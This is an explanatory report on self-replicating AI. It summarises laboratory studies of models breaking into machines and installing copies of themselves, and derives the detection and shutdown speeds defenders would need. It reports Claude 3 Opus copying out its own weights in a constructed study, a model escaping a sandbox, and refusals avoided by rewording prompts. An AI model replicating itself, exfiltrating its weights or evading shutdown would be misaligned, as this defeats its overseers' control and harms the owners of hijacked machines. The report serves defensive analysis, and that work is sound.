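# Finding and containing a self-replicating rogue AI across compute infrastructure

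## What it means for an AI to spread, and what containing it would require

A self-replicating AI sets up working copies of itself on other machines without a person carrying out the steps. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, uses the older term "autonomous replication and adaptation" and explains it as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. A self-replicating AI is *rogue* if it runs on machines whose owners never agreed to host it, or keeps running after its developer wants it stopped.

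A developer can stop a model that runs only on the developer's own computers by shutting those computers down. Once copies have reached machines elsewhere, "there is no single off switch", as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study from the group Palisade Research. Somebody has to find each copy, and somebody with authority over the machine it runs on has to act, while the remaining copies may go on producing new ones.

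Developers' own policies have given autonomous replication less weight. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it into a research category that does not delay releases.

### What a copy needs

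A *copy* here means a running instance of the AI that has its own model weights and agent software and can work without the instance it was copied from. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, stored in large files. Agent software, which papers often call a harness, is the program around a model that lets it run commands and pursue a task. Without it, a model only produces text. Air and colleagues also count the prompt, the written instructions that set the task, as a component. In one of their experiments, each new copy received the original prompt along with the files.

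The *host*, the machine on which a copy runs, needs enough disk space to store the weights and enough memory to hold them while the model works. The largest model that Air and colleagues copied has 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and takes up about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two data-centre GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A related model with 27 billion parameters needed only one such GPU. Both are *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run.

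Much smaller machines can run some models. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a one-billion-parameter model, a 768-megabyte file, on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A model can be small enough to fit in a machine's memory and still be far from able to break into a computer and install software there.

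A model can also run across several machines. Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, or about $825 in total. According to Saxton, the model produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 300-token paragraph would take about 13 minutes. Each box held one piece of the model, so a copy split this way would presumably stop if a box dropped out and wasn't replaced.

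The AI also needs a network connection and a way to obtain the next machine, whether by renting it, exploiting a software flaw or logging in with a stolen password. In 2025 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested these steps separately. The leading models did well at obtaining computing power, for example by using a cloud provider's interface, but struggled to install themselves on it and keep their access. Experiments in 2026 have made the finding on installation out of date. Air and colleagues now expect the main bottleneck outside a laboratory to be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable and are insecure enough to break into. They did not test this step.

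An AI can spread without copying its weights from host to host. In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, although nobody had suggested this. An agent that can do this needs to transfer little more than its agent software and prompt to each new host.

### Hosted models, worms and self-replicating AI

An AI can misbehave badly while its weights stay with its developer. In an incident that Air and colleagues discuss, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox (a closed test environment), but its weights did not move. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its programming agent, Claude Code, for 80–90% of the operations, but those operations all depended on a model that Anthropic could cut off. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging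 Face, which a later section covers, also raised the problem of stopping a model inside its developer's systems.

A conventional worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, with nobody directing each step. The WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, and NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, point out that every such worm ships with a fixed set of attacks, so that patching a finite list of flaws has been enough to interrupt its spread. (A patch for the flaw that both worms used had existed for months before either struck.)

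A self-replicating AI brings its own weights or fetches them, runs its model on the machines it has taken over, and plans each attack as it goes. If defenders patch one flaw, it can look for another on the same machine. Planning also makes it slower than a worm with fixed attack code, which spreads at the speed of the network. Guan and colleagues built a prototype and released it on an isolated test network, where it needed hundreds of model calls for each target. They think the slower spread gives defenders more time to respond, but expect this advantage to shrink as models and hardware improve.

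Some cases fall between these classes. In the Guan prototype, machines without a GPU ran the agent software but sent their questions to an infected machine that had one. They were infected but did not host a copy in the sense used here, and shutting down the GPU machine would leave them without a model until they reached another. In the Palisade experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not transfer their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model on the target instead. Had this happened outside a laboratory, Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut off the attacker, but not the open-weight model it had installed. Self-replicating prompts also fall between the classes, because they spread as text from one AI email assistant to another without copying any model weights.

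Air and colleagues separate *capability*, whether an AI can replicate if it tries, from *propensity*, whether it tries. Their own experiments measured capability, because a person instructed the AI to break in and copy itself. The evidence on propensity is older and comes from constructed situations. In one study they cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The British institute reported no spontaneous attempts at replication up to 2025, even as measured capability rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

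The two origins pose different problems for defenders. A person can choose any open-weight model, pay for the first servers and release the AI again after a clean-up. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, acting on its own initiative would first have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and then find hardware large enough to run them. Air and colleagues add that it might avoid both obstacles by using a smaller model instead.

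### Whether it has happened outside a laboratory

As of the end of October 2026, there was no publicly known, confirmed case of an AI sustaining its own spread outside a laboratory. Saxton quotes the Anthropic researchers as writing of their own experiments, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". On 31 October, Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future development.

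The laboratory successes were against easy targets. The Palisade targets each had a single simple flaw and no defences. Every machine on the Guan network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The emulated devices in Anthropic's test could be entered without a password, and its researchers call the results an upper bound for that reason. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports a stronger objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux. He said that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit orders to spread, and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed".

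The objection that the test machines were left vulnerable is a good one, since nobody has measured how well an AI of this kind performs against ordinary defended machines. The objection that the AI was told to spread is weaker, because anyone who released such an AI on purpose would give it the same instructions. The lack of a confirmed case is also weak evidence against small outbreaks, because a copy on a machine that nobody monitors would go unreported.

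### Who can switch the machine off

Who can stop a copy depends on which of four settings it runs in. The simplest is the developer's own cluster, where one organisation has both the authority and the means to stop it. The largest models, some of which may have more than 5 trillion parameters, have to run in data centres, which Nolan explains makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down.

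A cloud provider can stop a rented server or suspend the account, whoever the customer is. But it has to know which customer to investigate, and the spending would not stand out, because renting the hardware for the Palisade models cost between $1 and $8 an hour. Copies can also be spread across providers. In one Palisade experiment, a model copied itself along a chain of four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three companies, none of which could have stopped more than two of the machines.

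The owners of hijacked servers have every right to switch them off but usually don't know there is a reason to. Each owner has to learn of the problem and act separately. Removing the machine where the outbreak began may achieve little. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a widely distributed worm of this type may keep operating without it. The measures that still work are dividing networks into segments, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected hosts and patching, and each network's operator has to carry them out.

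A rogue AI is hardest to contain on privately owned consumer hardware, such as home computers, TV boxes, and smart ovens. Owners can unplug an infected device, but they have little reason to suspect it. No company controls where small open-weight models run, and Nolan describes how an AI could spread across millions of poorly secured devices with no central way to shut it down. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on such devices to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but still be hard to shut down.

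### Containment in a network of ten machines

An invented example shows how the quantities that matter for containment are related. A company has ten servers, each able to host one copy of the AI, and one of them starts with a copy. Each copy makes one new working copy every two days on average, a *replication rate* of 0.5 per day. Each new copy is equally likely to land on any of the ten servers. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the chance that a server already has a copy.

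Eight of the ten servers have monitoring that would reveal a copy, so *coverage*, the share of possible hosts on which a copy would be detected, is 80%. On those eight, a copy runs for one day before staff detect it (the *detection delay*) and for another half day before they stop it (the *shutdown delay*). On the other two, a copy runs for ten days, until the company happens to reinstall the machine.

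A copy on a monitored server therefore makes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 new copies in its lifetime, and a copy on an unmonitored server makes 0.5 × 10 = 5. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies one copy makes before it is gone:

R = (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.6

Each generation is 1.6 times the size of the last (R = 1.6) until free servers run short. Even if the staff stopped every copy on the eight monitored servers the instant it appeared, R would still be 1.0 because of the two unmonitored servers. Monitoring all ten servers, without responding any faster, would lower R to 0.75. The population dies out when R is below 1, and at 0.75 the first copy leads to about four copies in total, including itself. Reinstalling the two unmonitored servers after three days instead of ten would also bring R below 1, to 0.9.

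*Containment* means keeping the number of copies from growing, even if some remain. *Eradication* means removing every copy, including stored weights that could be run again. If the staff stop the copy on server 4 but leave its files on the disk, they have not eradicated it. If they wipe server 4 while a copy on server 5 still holds a password for server 4, that copy may soon spread back to the clean machine, which is called *recontamination*.

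A rogue AI that runs on an open-weight model cannot be fully eradicated, because the weights remain on public sites. Defenders can at best remove every running copy and every installation left on a host. Anthropic's advice in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) is to harden systems against replicators but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", which allows for the possibility that defenders won't achieve even that.

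Three bodies of theory apply to the staff's problem. Search theory covers where to look first when there isn't enough time or equipment to look everywhere, such as which of the two unmonitored servers to inspect today. Graph searching covers the order in which to clear connected machines so that copies cannot return to the clean ones. Epidemic theory covers how fast the staff must remove copies to keep R below 1, which depends on the replication rate, a number we simply assumed in the example.

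## How fast copies appear: the laboratory measurements

The ten-server example assumed that each copy makes a new one every two days. Experiments published in 2026 found very different rates. In one, an AI set up a working copy on a new machine about every 54 minutes. In another, the AI took about five days to reach half of a network of 33 machines.

### How often an attempt succeeds

To copy itself to someone else's machine, an AI has to break in and then install a working copy. Before 2026, researchers had tested these two stages only separately.

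RepliBench, the test set UK AISI used in 2025, contains 86 tasks in 20 families, including some on getting model weights out of a developer's systems. The institute tested five frontier models and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they completed many of the components and were improving rapidly. One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. This score is lenient because a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task would be credited with solving it about half the time.

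Air and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) on the installation stage. Pan's team gave an agent direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and produced a working copy in 70% of trials.

The Palisade experiments joined the two stages. In most runs, a single GPU server held two containers, which are isolated software environments that behave like separate machines. One contained the agent, and the other contained a web application with deliberate security flaws. The agent received one prompt telling it to break in and install a full copy of a model and its agent software, and then worked without help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The team did more than 1,000 runs, using 22 versions of the prompt.

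The table shows Air and colleagues' results for the Qwen and Claude models on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model doing the copying | Model installed | Runs | Took full control of target | Produced working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 81% | 13% |
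| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 97% | 81% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, did so in 33% of runs.

Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15%. But the refusals were inconsistent, and rewording the prompt could avoid them. Anyone releasing a self-replicating AI on purpose would use a wording that worked, so the higher success rates, which exclude refusals, apply in that case.

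For most of these models, installation was harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. Among runs that gained control, Qwen3.6-27B completed the installation in 16 of 28 (57%), Claude Opus 4.6 in 29 of 35 (83%), and Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 30 (30%).

Guan and colleagues, the University of Toronto-led team behind *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested installation separately by giving their agent the passwords to five GPU machines. It set up a full copy, with its own model running on the machine, in 68.8% of 32 attempts. When the new instance could use a model running elsewhere, the rate was 93.8%. They attribute most of the gap to ordinary engineering problems, such as missing software and model servers that failed to start. Air and colleagues had similar problems, with transfers timing out or the agent running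 out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Better agent software would probably fix much of this without better models.

In a growing population, most copies are made by earlier copies, so it matters whether later generations replicate as well as the first. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. Each stage used different targets, so the fall may not be due to the copies themselves. Anthropic's researchers found that the success rate for installing a model rose from 45% to as much as 84% when agents passed debugging notes to the next generation, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Defenders therefore can't count on an outbreak weakening as it spreads.

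### From copying time to doubling time

Air and colleagues put the time for one replication at 30 to 60 minutes. Their clearest measurement comes from the chain of rented machines in four countries. Qwen3.6-27B received a single prompt on the first machine, and the three further copies took 2 hours 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each. Each copy made at most one successor, and the researchers stopped the experiment at four copies, with the last still working and able to continue.

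If every copy kept making new ones at the same pace, suitable machines never ran out and nobody intervened, the number of copies would double every 54 minutes. A single copy would become 1,024 after ten doublings, or about nine hours.

That calculation has every attempt succeeding. If only a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, and each attempt takes a time *T* whether or not it works, the population grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in each round. The doubling time is then:

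doubling time = *T* × ln 2 / ln(1 + *p*)

If one attempt in three succeeds, which is close to the measured rate for Qwen3.6-27B, the population grows by a third every 54 minutes and doubles in about 2.2 hours. The next table applies the formula to other success rates from the Palisade experiments, keeping *T* at 54 minutes.

| Success per attempt | Doubling time | Time to 1,024 copies |
|---|---|---|
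| 100% | 54 minutes | 9 hours |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B, first copy) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first copy) | 3.6 hours | 36 hours |
| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third copy) | 10.6 hours | 4.4 days |

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 would be misleading here because Claude installed Qwen3.5-122B, so any further spread would depend on how well Qwen replicates. If one Claude instance did all the installing, it would add about 22 copies of Qwen a day at this pace, and the total would grow linearly.

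The 54-minute figure is favourable because it comes from a chain in which every hop worked. If each hop had a one-in-three chance of success, all three would succeed only about once in 27 tries.

If one in three attempts succeeds and each attempt takes 54 minutes, the replication rate is about nine new copies per copy per day. That is 18 times the rate in the ten-server example, and the reproduction number would also be 18 times higher if defenders responded no faster.

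### Why the Toronto worm spread more slowly

Nobody has observed a population of copies doubling every few hours. The Toronto experiment came closest to testing this, because each new instance could attack further machines. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines that included servers, workstations and small connected devices. They report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

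The worm took about five days to reach half the machines. It would have filled the network in under five hours if it had doubled every 54 minutes, or in about 11 hours if it had doubled every 2.2 hours. Growth was linear at first and then slowed. The reported averages work out to roughly 3.3 new machines a day over the first five days and 2 a day after that.

Under linear growth, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At 3.3 machines a day, going from one machine to two takes about seven hours, while going from eight to 16 takes about two and a half days. The replication rate per infected machine therefore fell from around three a day at the start to around 0.1 a day by the end of the week. The ten-server example's rate of 0.5 a day is within this range.

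The Toronto worm spread slowly because it made few attempts. Across the 15 runs it made 954 attempts on machines, or about 64 per network in a week, counting all its instances together. A single copy working at the pace of the Palisade chain would make about 188 in a week. Of the worm's attempts, 306 (32%) ended with a new instance running, which is almost the same rate as Qwen3.6-27B achieved in the Palisade tests.

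Each Toronto attempt was slow because it required hundreds of calls to the model, and the supply of model time was fixed. To run all 15 networks at once, the researchers served every instance from a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which could handle about ten simultaneous requests per network. Newly infected machines sent their requests to this pool and added no capacity to it. Once a network had more than about ten active instances, they presumably competed for model time, and extra instances could do little to speed up the spread. If each new copy had added its own GPU, capacity would have grown with the number of copies.

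The pool is probably not the whole explanation, because a few early instances should not have been enough to fill it. Guan and colleagues attribute the later slowdown to the size of the network and to the remaining machines, which were the hardest to break into. The instances also reserved targets so that no two would attack the same machine, which avoided wasted effort but left fewer targets available as the worm spread.

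The shared pool makes the Toronto figures hard to apply to a real outbreak. It slowed later growth but gave the first instance more computing power than a worm starting from one GPU would have, and the researchers warn that their spreading times may be too short for that reason. The main runs produced no copies in the sense used here, because no infected machine ran its own model. Only five of the 33 machines were designated as having GPUs, so the network could have hosted at most five full copies, however long the experiment lasted.

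Guan and colleagues also state that surviving instances can retake machines that defenders have cleaned. If a GPU machine goes down, the other instances send their requests to another GPU machine, and they can attack the cleaned machine again. The worm was designed to do this, but nobody cleaned machines during the runs, so there is no measurement of how quickly it would retake them. It could be quick where the original flaw is still there, because the instances share the passwords they find.

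Slow hardware has a similar effect to a shortage of GPUs. If an attack took 300 model calls of 300 tokens each (an assumption for illustration), the model on Anthropic's 15 linked TV boxes would need 2.7 days just to write its output at 0.39 tokens a second. This fits the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect.

Their study is also the most recent test of replication itself. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model across eight emulated devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. In a separate test, a 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect models of this size to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical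 rate.

### How realistic the tests were

None of these experiments required the AI to search for vulnerable machines among mostly secure ones. The Palisade prompt named the target, and every machine on the Toronto network was vulnerable and reachable from the others. A rogue AI outside the laboratory would lose time on machines that it could not enter or that lacked the hardware to run it. It would also face monitoring software and staff trying to remove it.

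Data transfer could also be slower. Sending the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B over a connection that uploads 50 megabits a second would take more than five hours. A copy could avoid this delay by downloading the weights from a public site, if the new machine had a faster connection.

Harder targets can slow growth considerably. Qwen3.6-27B took control of 58% of its targets and completed 57% of the installations that followed. If only one break-in attempt in 100 worked against ordinary machines, with installation as reliable as before and each failed attempt still taking 54 minutes, the doubling time would rise from 2.2 hours to about four and a half days. At one in 1,000, it would be about 45 days. An AI that gave up quickly on well-defended machines would spread faster. No one has measured the real break-in success rate, so the doubling time on the open internet could be anywhere from hours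 to months.

Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also criticised the tests. They were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar techniques than about an AI running wild on its own. But an outbreak started by a criminal could spread just as fast, because the criminal could release the same software.

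According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics argue that the Anthropic experiment did not show self-replication because the model in control ran somewhere other than on the devices. They are right under the definition of a copy used here. GLM-5.2 did the work, but the devices received a much smaller model, and the researchers say models of that size cannot yet reliably complete the whole process. The same criticism applies to the Palisade runs with Claude and GPT, but not to the chain across four countries, where Qwen3.6-27B transferred its own weights and each copy then carried out the next replication.

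Air and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were weak. They note that real web applications usually have several layers of defence and rarely expose login details as theirs did. They argue that AI systems are getting better at breaking in regardless, and that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in. This is a fair defence of the claim that models can replicate, since installing a model on a machine is much the same task however the AI got there. But it does not justify using the Palisade figures to predict growth, because the growth rate depends directly on how often break-ins succeed.

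The Toronto team used more realistic flaws, drawn from standard catalogues of weaknesses found in real systems, including some that attackers are known to have exploited. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given access to the published information, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on those machines. The test was still artificial in that every machine had a flaw and no one was defending them. A badly maintained internal network could come fairly close to those conditions, and a cluster of GPU servers that share passwords might allow growth nearer to the Palisade pace.

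The measured rates are also going out of date. Claude's success rate in the Palisade test rose from 6% to 81% between models released nine months apart. The target was the same, and how often Claude broke in hardly changed. For models released since spring 2026, the published figures are more likely to be too low than too high on similar targets.

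## How quickly copies must be found and stopped

Nobody knows how fast copies would multiply on the open internet, but for any given replication rate, defenders can work out how soon they have to stop a copy after it starts and what share of the possible hosts they have to watch.

### How long a copy can be allowed to run

Let *b* be the replication rate per day and *L* the average lifetime of a copy in days. A copy that makes *b* new copies a day for *L* days makes *bL* in total, so the reproduction number is:

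R = *bL*

To keep R below 1, the average lifetime of a copy must be shorter than 1/*b*, the average time one copy takes to make another. If each copy makes one new copy a day, defenders have to stop the average copy within a day. At nine new copies a day, roughly the rate in the laboratory measurements when one attempt in three succeeded, they have about 2 hours 40 minutes.

How long a copy runs depends on where it lands. A share *c* of new copies, the coverage, start on machines where defenders would detect them. These copies run for the detection delay *D* plus the shutdown delay *S*. The rest start on unwatched machines and run for a longer time *U*, until something unrelated stops them, such as the owner reinstalling the machine. The average lifetime is therefore:

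*L* = *c*(*D* + *S*) + (1 − *c*)*U*

Setting *L* below 1/*b* and solving for *c* gives the coverage that defenders need:

*c* > (*U* − 1/*b*) / (*U* − *D* − *S*)

This holds when *D* + *S* is shorter than 1/*b* and *U* is longer than 1/*b*. If *D* + *S* is longer than 1/*b*, even detected copies replace themselves before defenders stop them, and no amount of coverage is enough. If *U* is shorter than 1/*b*, the population dies out without any monitoring.

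Suppose that defenders take half a day to detect and stop a copy on a watched machine, and that a copy on an unwatched machine runs for 30 days. Coverage then has to exceed (30 − 1)/(30 − 0.5), or 98.3%, if each copy makes one new copy a day, and (30 − 7)/(30 − 0.5), or 78.0%, if each makes one a week.

The first figure is so high because one copy on an unwatched machine makes 30 others before it stops. Missing 1.7% of new copies therefore adds about 0.5 to R. The copies that defenders catch add another 0.5, because each has half a day to spread.

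Half a day is an assumption, and a later section gives measured response times from OpenAI's July 2026 incident. Thirty days is also an assumption and may be too short. Dumitraș (2015) found that a fix for a known flaw in Adobe Reader took 152 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, and owners who leave a known flaw open that long probably won't notice a quiet copy within a month.

The next table gives the coverage needed under other assumptions.

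| New copies per copy | *D* + *S* = 12 hours, *U* = 30 days | *D* + *S* = 1 hour, *U* = 30 days | *D* + *S* = 12 hours, *U* = 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 78.0% | 76.8% | 31.6% |
| One every two days | 94.9% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| One a day | 98.3% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
| Nine a day | No coverage is enough | 99.8% | No coverage is enough |

At nine copies a day, containment is possible if defenders respond in one hour, but not if they take 12. At the slower rates, responding faster hardly changes the coverage needed, because most of the spread comes from copies that nobody detects. Shortening the life of those copies helps much more, and defenders could do this without detection by reinstalling machines on a schedule. With a 20-day cycle, a copy arriving at a random moment would have an average of ten days before the next reinstall. However, another copy could still break into the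 machine afterward.

### When copies gather on unwatched machines

In the formula, *c* is the share of new copies that land on monitored machines. It is likely to be lower than the share of all machines that are monitored, because an owner who doesn't monitor a machine probably doesn't patch it either. Break-ins would then succeed more often on unmonitored machines, even if the AI makes no effort to avoid detection.

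Suppose an unwatched machine is five times as likely as a watched one to receive a copy. At one new copy a day, defenders would have to watch 99.7% of machines to catch 98.3% of copies. At one a week, they would have to watch 94.7% of machines, compared with 78.0% if watched and unwatched machines were equally likely to receive a copy.

Smaller models make this problem worse. Air and colleagues note that the two smaller Qwen models that replicated in their tests would fit on high-end consumer graphics cards, and they expect containment to become much harder once self-replication reaches consumer hardware. Few home computers are monitored for this kind of intrusion.

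Unwatched machines also tend to share networks with other unwatched machines, so a copy on one of them may spread mostly to others like it. A single average then hides the part of the outbreak that is growing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a model of unsafe behaviour spreading between AI agents. It sorts agents into types and uses the rates at which each type infects each of the others. The same method applies here, although the paper's model doesn't involve copying weights.

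At one new copy a week, a copy on an unwatched machine makes 4.3 others in 30 days. If more than 23% of those land on other unwatched machines, each such copy more than replaces itself there, and the outbreak continues even if defenders stop every copy elsewhere the instant it appears. At one new copy a day, the limit is 3.3%. (The shape of the network matters too, as a later section explains.)

A copy that runs for a long time, such as a month, can also break into machines with unreliable attacks, because it has time to keep retrying. In the Toronto experiment, individual break-ins often failed, but *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that the surviving instances kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked.

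### How luck and a shortage of hosts help

Because R is an average, an outbreak that starts from one copy can die out by luck even when R is well above 1. If each copy again makes one new copy a day, but coverage is only 90%, R is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 30), or 3.45. The first copy still has a 90% chance of landing on a watched machine, where it will probably make no copies in the half-day before it is stopped. Assuming that copying happens at random moments and lifetimes are fixed, about 83% of outbreaks that start from one copy would die out.

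Defenders who stopped several small outbreaks might therefore wrongly conclude that their containment was working. A person who releases an AI on purpose can keep trying, and after ten separate single-copy starts, the chance that all ten had died out would be only 15%.

Experiments with AI agents show a similar unevenness. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied an infection that passes between agents through shared memory, again without copying weights. Among agents infected early enough to have time to spread it, 43% infected no others, and the most infectious fifth caused 62% of the spread. R fell below 1 later in the runs as uninfected agents became scarce, and total infections grew roughly linearly.

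A shortage of hosts would slow a rogue AI in the same way. If half of the suitable machines already have a copy, half of all attempts to spread are wasted unless the copies coordinate, so an outbreak that began with R at 2 stops growing. The shortage could take effect early if few unwatched machines have the hardware to run the model.

If copies can retake the machines that defenders clean, the number of infected machines levels off instead of falling to zero. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects this for a worm that spreads between AI agents, assuming that each infected agent tries to infect five others per cycle and that operators reset 5% of infected agents per cycle. Even with the most resistant model tested, on which 40% of attacks succeeded, about 95% of agents would remain infected. This figure comes from an equation, not an observed outbreak, and its exact value depends on the assumed reset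 rate.

### What made SARS easier to stop than influenza

Epidemiologists derived the same condition for diseases. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) found that whether health authorities can stop an outbreak without a vaccine, by isolating people with symptoms and tracing their contacts, depends as much on the share of spread that happens before symptoms as on how infectious the disease is.

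They call the share of infections that come from people without symptoms θ (theta), and the reproduction number without any intervention R₀. If authorities isolate a share ε of patients as soon as symptoms appear, the reproduction number falls to:

R = R₀(1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation, this is below 1 when θ is less than 1/R₀, meaning that each person infects fewer than one other, on average, before showing symptoms.

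For a rogue AI, detection takes the place of symptoms. R₀ becomes *bU*, the number of copies that one copy would make if nobody looked for it. ε becomes the coverage *c*, and θ becomes (*D* + *S*)/*U*. Substituting these into the equation gives the coverage formula derived above.

θ can also include the copies that defenders never detect, just as Fraser and colleagues include infections from people who never develop symptoms. This lets us compare an AI with their estimates for four diseases. The AI rows below are illustrations that assume 90% coverage, a half-day response and 30 days on unwatched machines.

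| Outbreak | R₀ | Share of spread before symptoms or shutdown | Limit for control by isolation alone (1/R₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | 25–50% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | up to 20% | 10–25% |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | 5% at the highest R₀ |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | 20% at the highest R₀ |
| AI, one new copy a week | 4.3 | 11.5% | 23% |
| AI, one new copy a day | 30 | 11.5% | 3.3% |

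An AI that makes one copy a week is about as hard to contain as the milder cases of smallpox, and a fast response on 90% of machines would contain it. At one copy a day, the same response fails by a wide margin because the AI's R₀ is higher than that of any of the four diseases.

Fraser and colleagues concluded that isolating patients was enough to control SARS. Isolation that was 90% effective could not guarantee control of smallpox, but adding contact tracing could. They expected influenza to be very hard to control even with both measures, because so much of it spreads before symptoms. Delays in isolating patients make control harder in the same way that spread before symptoms does. In Hong Kong, SARS patients still waited two days or more to reach hospital, although the wait shortened during the outbreak.

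Contact tracing has a fairly direct equivalent for rogue AI. When staff find a copy, they can use its logs and network connections to find the machines it reached, including unmonitored ones. In the disease model, tracing reduced spread by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90% effective, assuming tracers found every contact immediately. Tracing would probably work less well in an AI outbreak, because an undetected copy gives tracers no starting point for finding its successors.

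Fraser and colleagues recommend estimating θ from the first few hundred cases of a new disease. Defenders could try the same with the first few hundred copies by checking how many were made before anyone detected the parent copy. Their estimate would be too low, because the sample would miss whole branches of the outbreak on unwatched machines.

### When the staff can no longer keep up

The coverage formula uses the same shutdown delay regardless of how many copies there are. In practice, staff can clean only a limited number of machines a day. Once detections come in faster than that, a queue forms, copies run longer before they are shut down, and R rises.

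Suppose that staff can clean *K* machines a day. A population of *N* copies makes *bN* new ones a day, so the staff gain ground only while *bN* is less than *K*. Their limit is:

*N* = *K*/*b*

Above that number they fall further behind each day, even if they know where every copy is.

With 1,000 machines cleaned a day and a population that doubles daily, the limit is about 1,443 copies, which the outbreak reaches 10.5 days after the first copy. (Doubling daily corresponds to a *b* of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. It is less than 1 because new copies begin copying before the day is over.)

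Small differences in timing have large effects near the limit. If cleaning starts on day 10, when there are 1,024 copies, the staff remove them all in just under two days. If it starts on day 11, when there are 2,048, the population keeps growing despite the cleaning and reaches about 79,000 a week later.

Hiring more people extends the deadline only a little. Doubling the number of machines cleaned per day adds one doubling time, which here is one day. Cleaning ten times as many adds 3.3 days. The speed of the outbreak matters far more. If the population doubled every 2.2 hours, as it would at the laboratory pace with one attempt in three succeeding, the limit would be about 130 copies and the deadline less than 16 hours. If it doubled every four and a half days, the limit would be about 6,500 copies and the deadline 57 days.

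These figures favour the defenders because they are based on the assumption that every cleaning removes a copy. Shakkottai and Srikant (2006), in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, modelled a fixed set of servers handing out patches to infected and healthy machines alike. Their example was the Code-Red worm of 2001, with 360,000 vulnerable machines, of which the servers could patch about 7,800 every 33 minutes. Infections still peaked at about 230,000 machines, and removing the worm took around 25 hours. They concluded that a fixed number of servers has almost no effect until most of the machines are infected.

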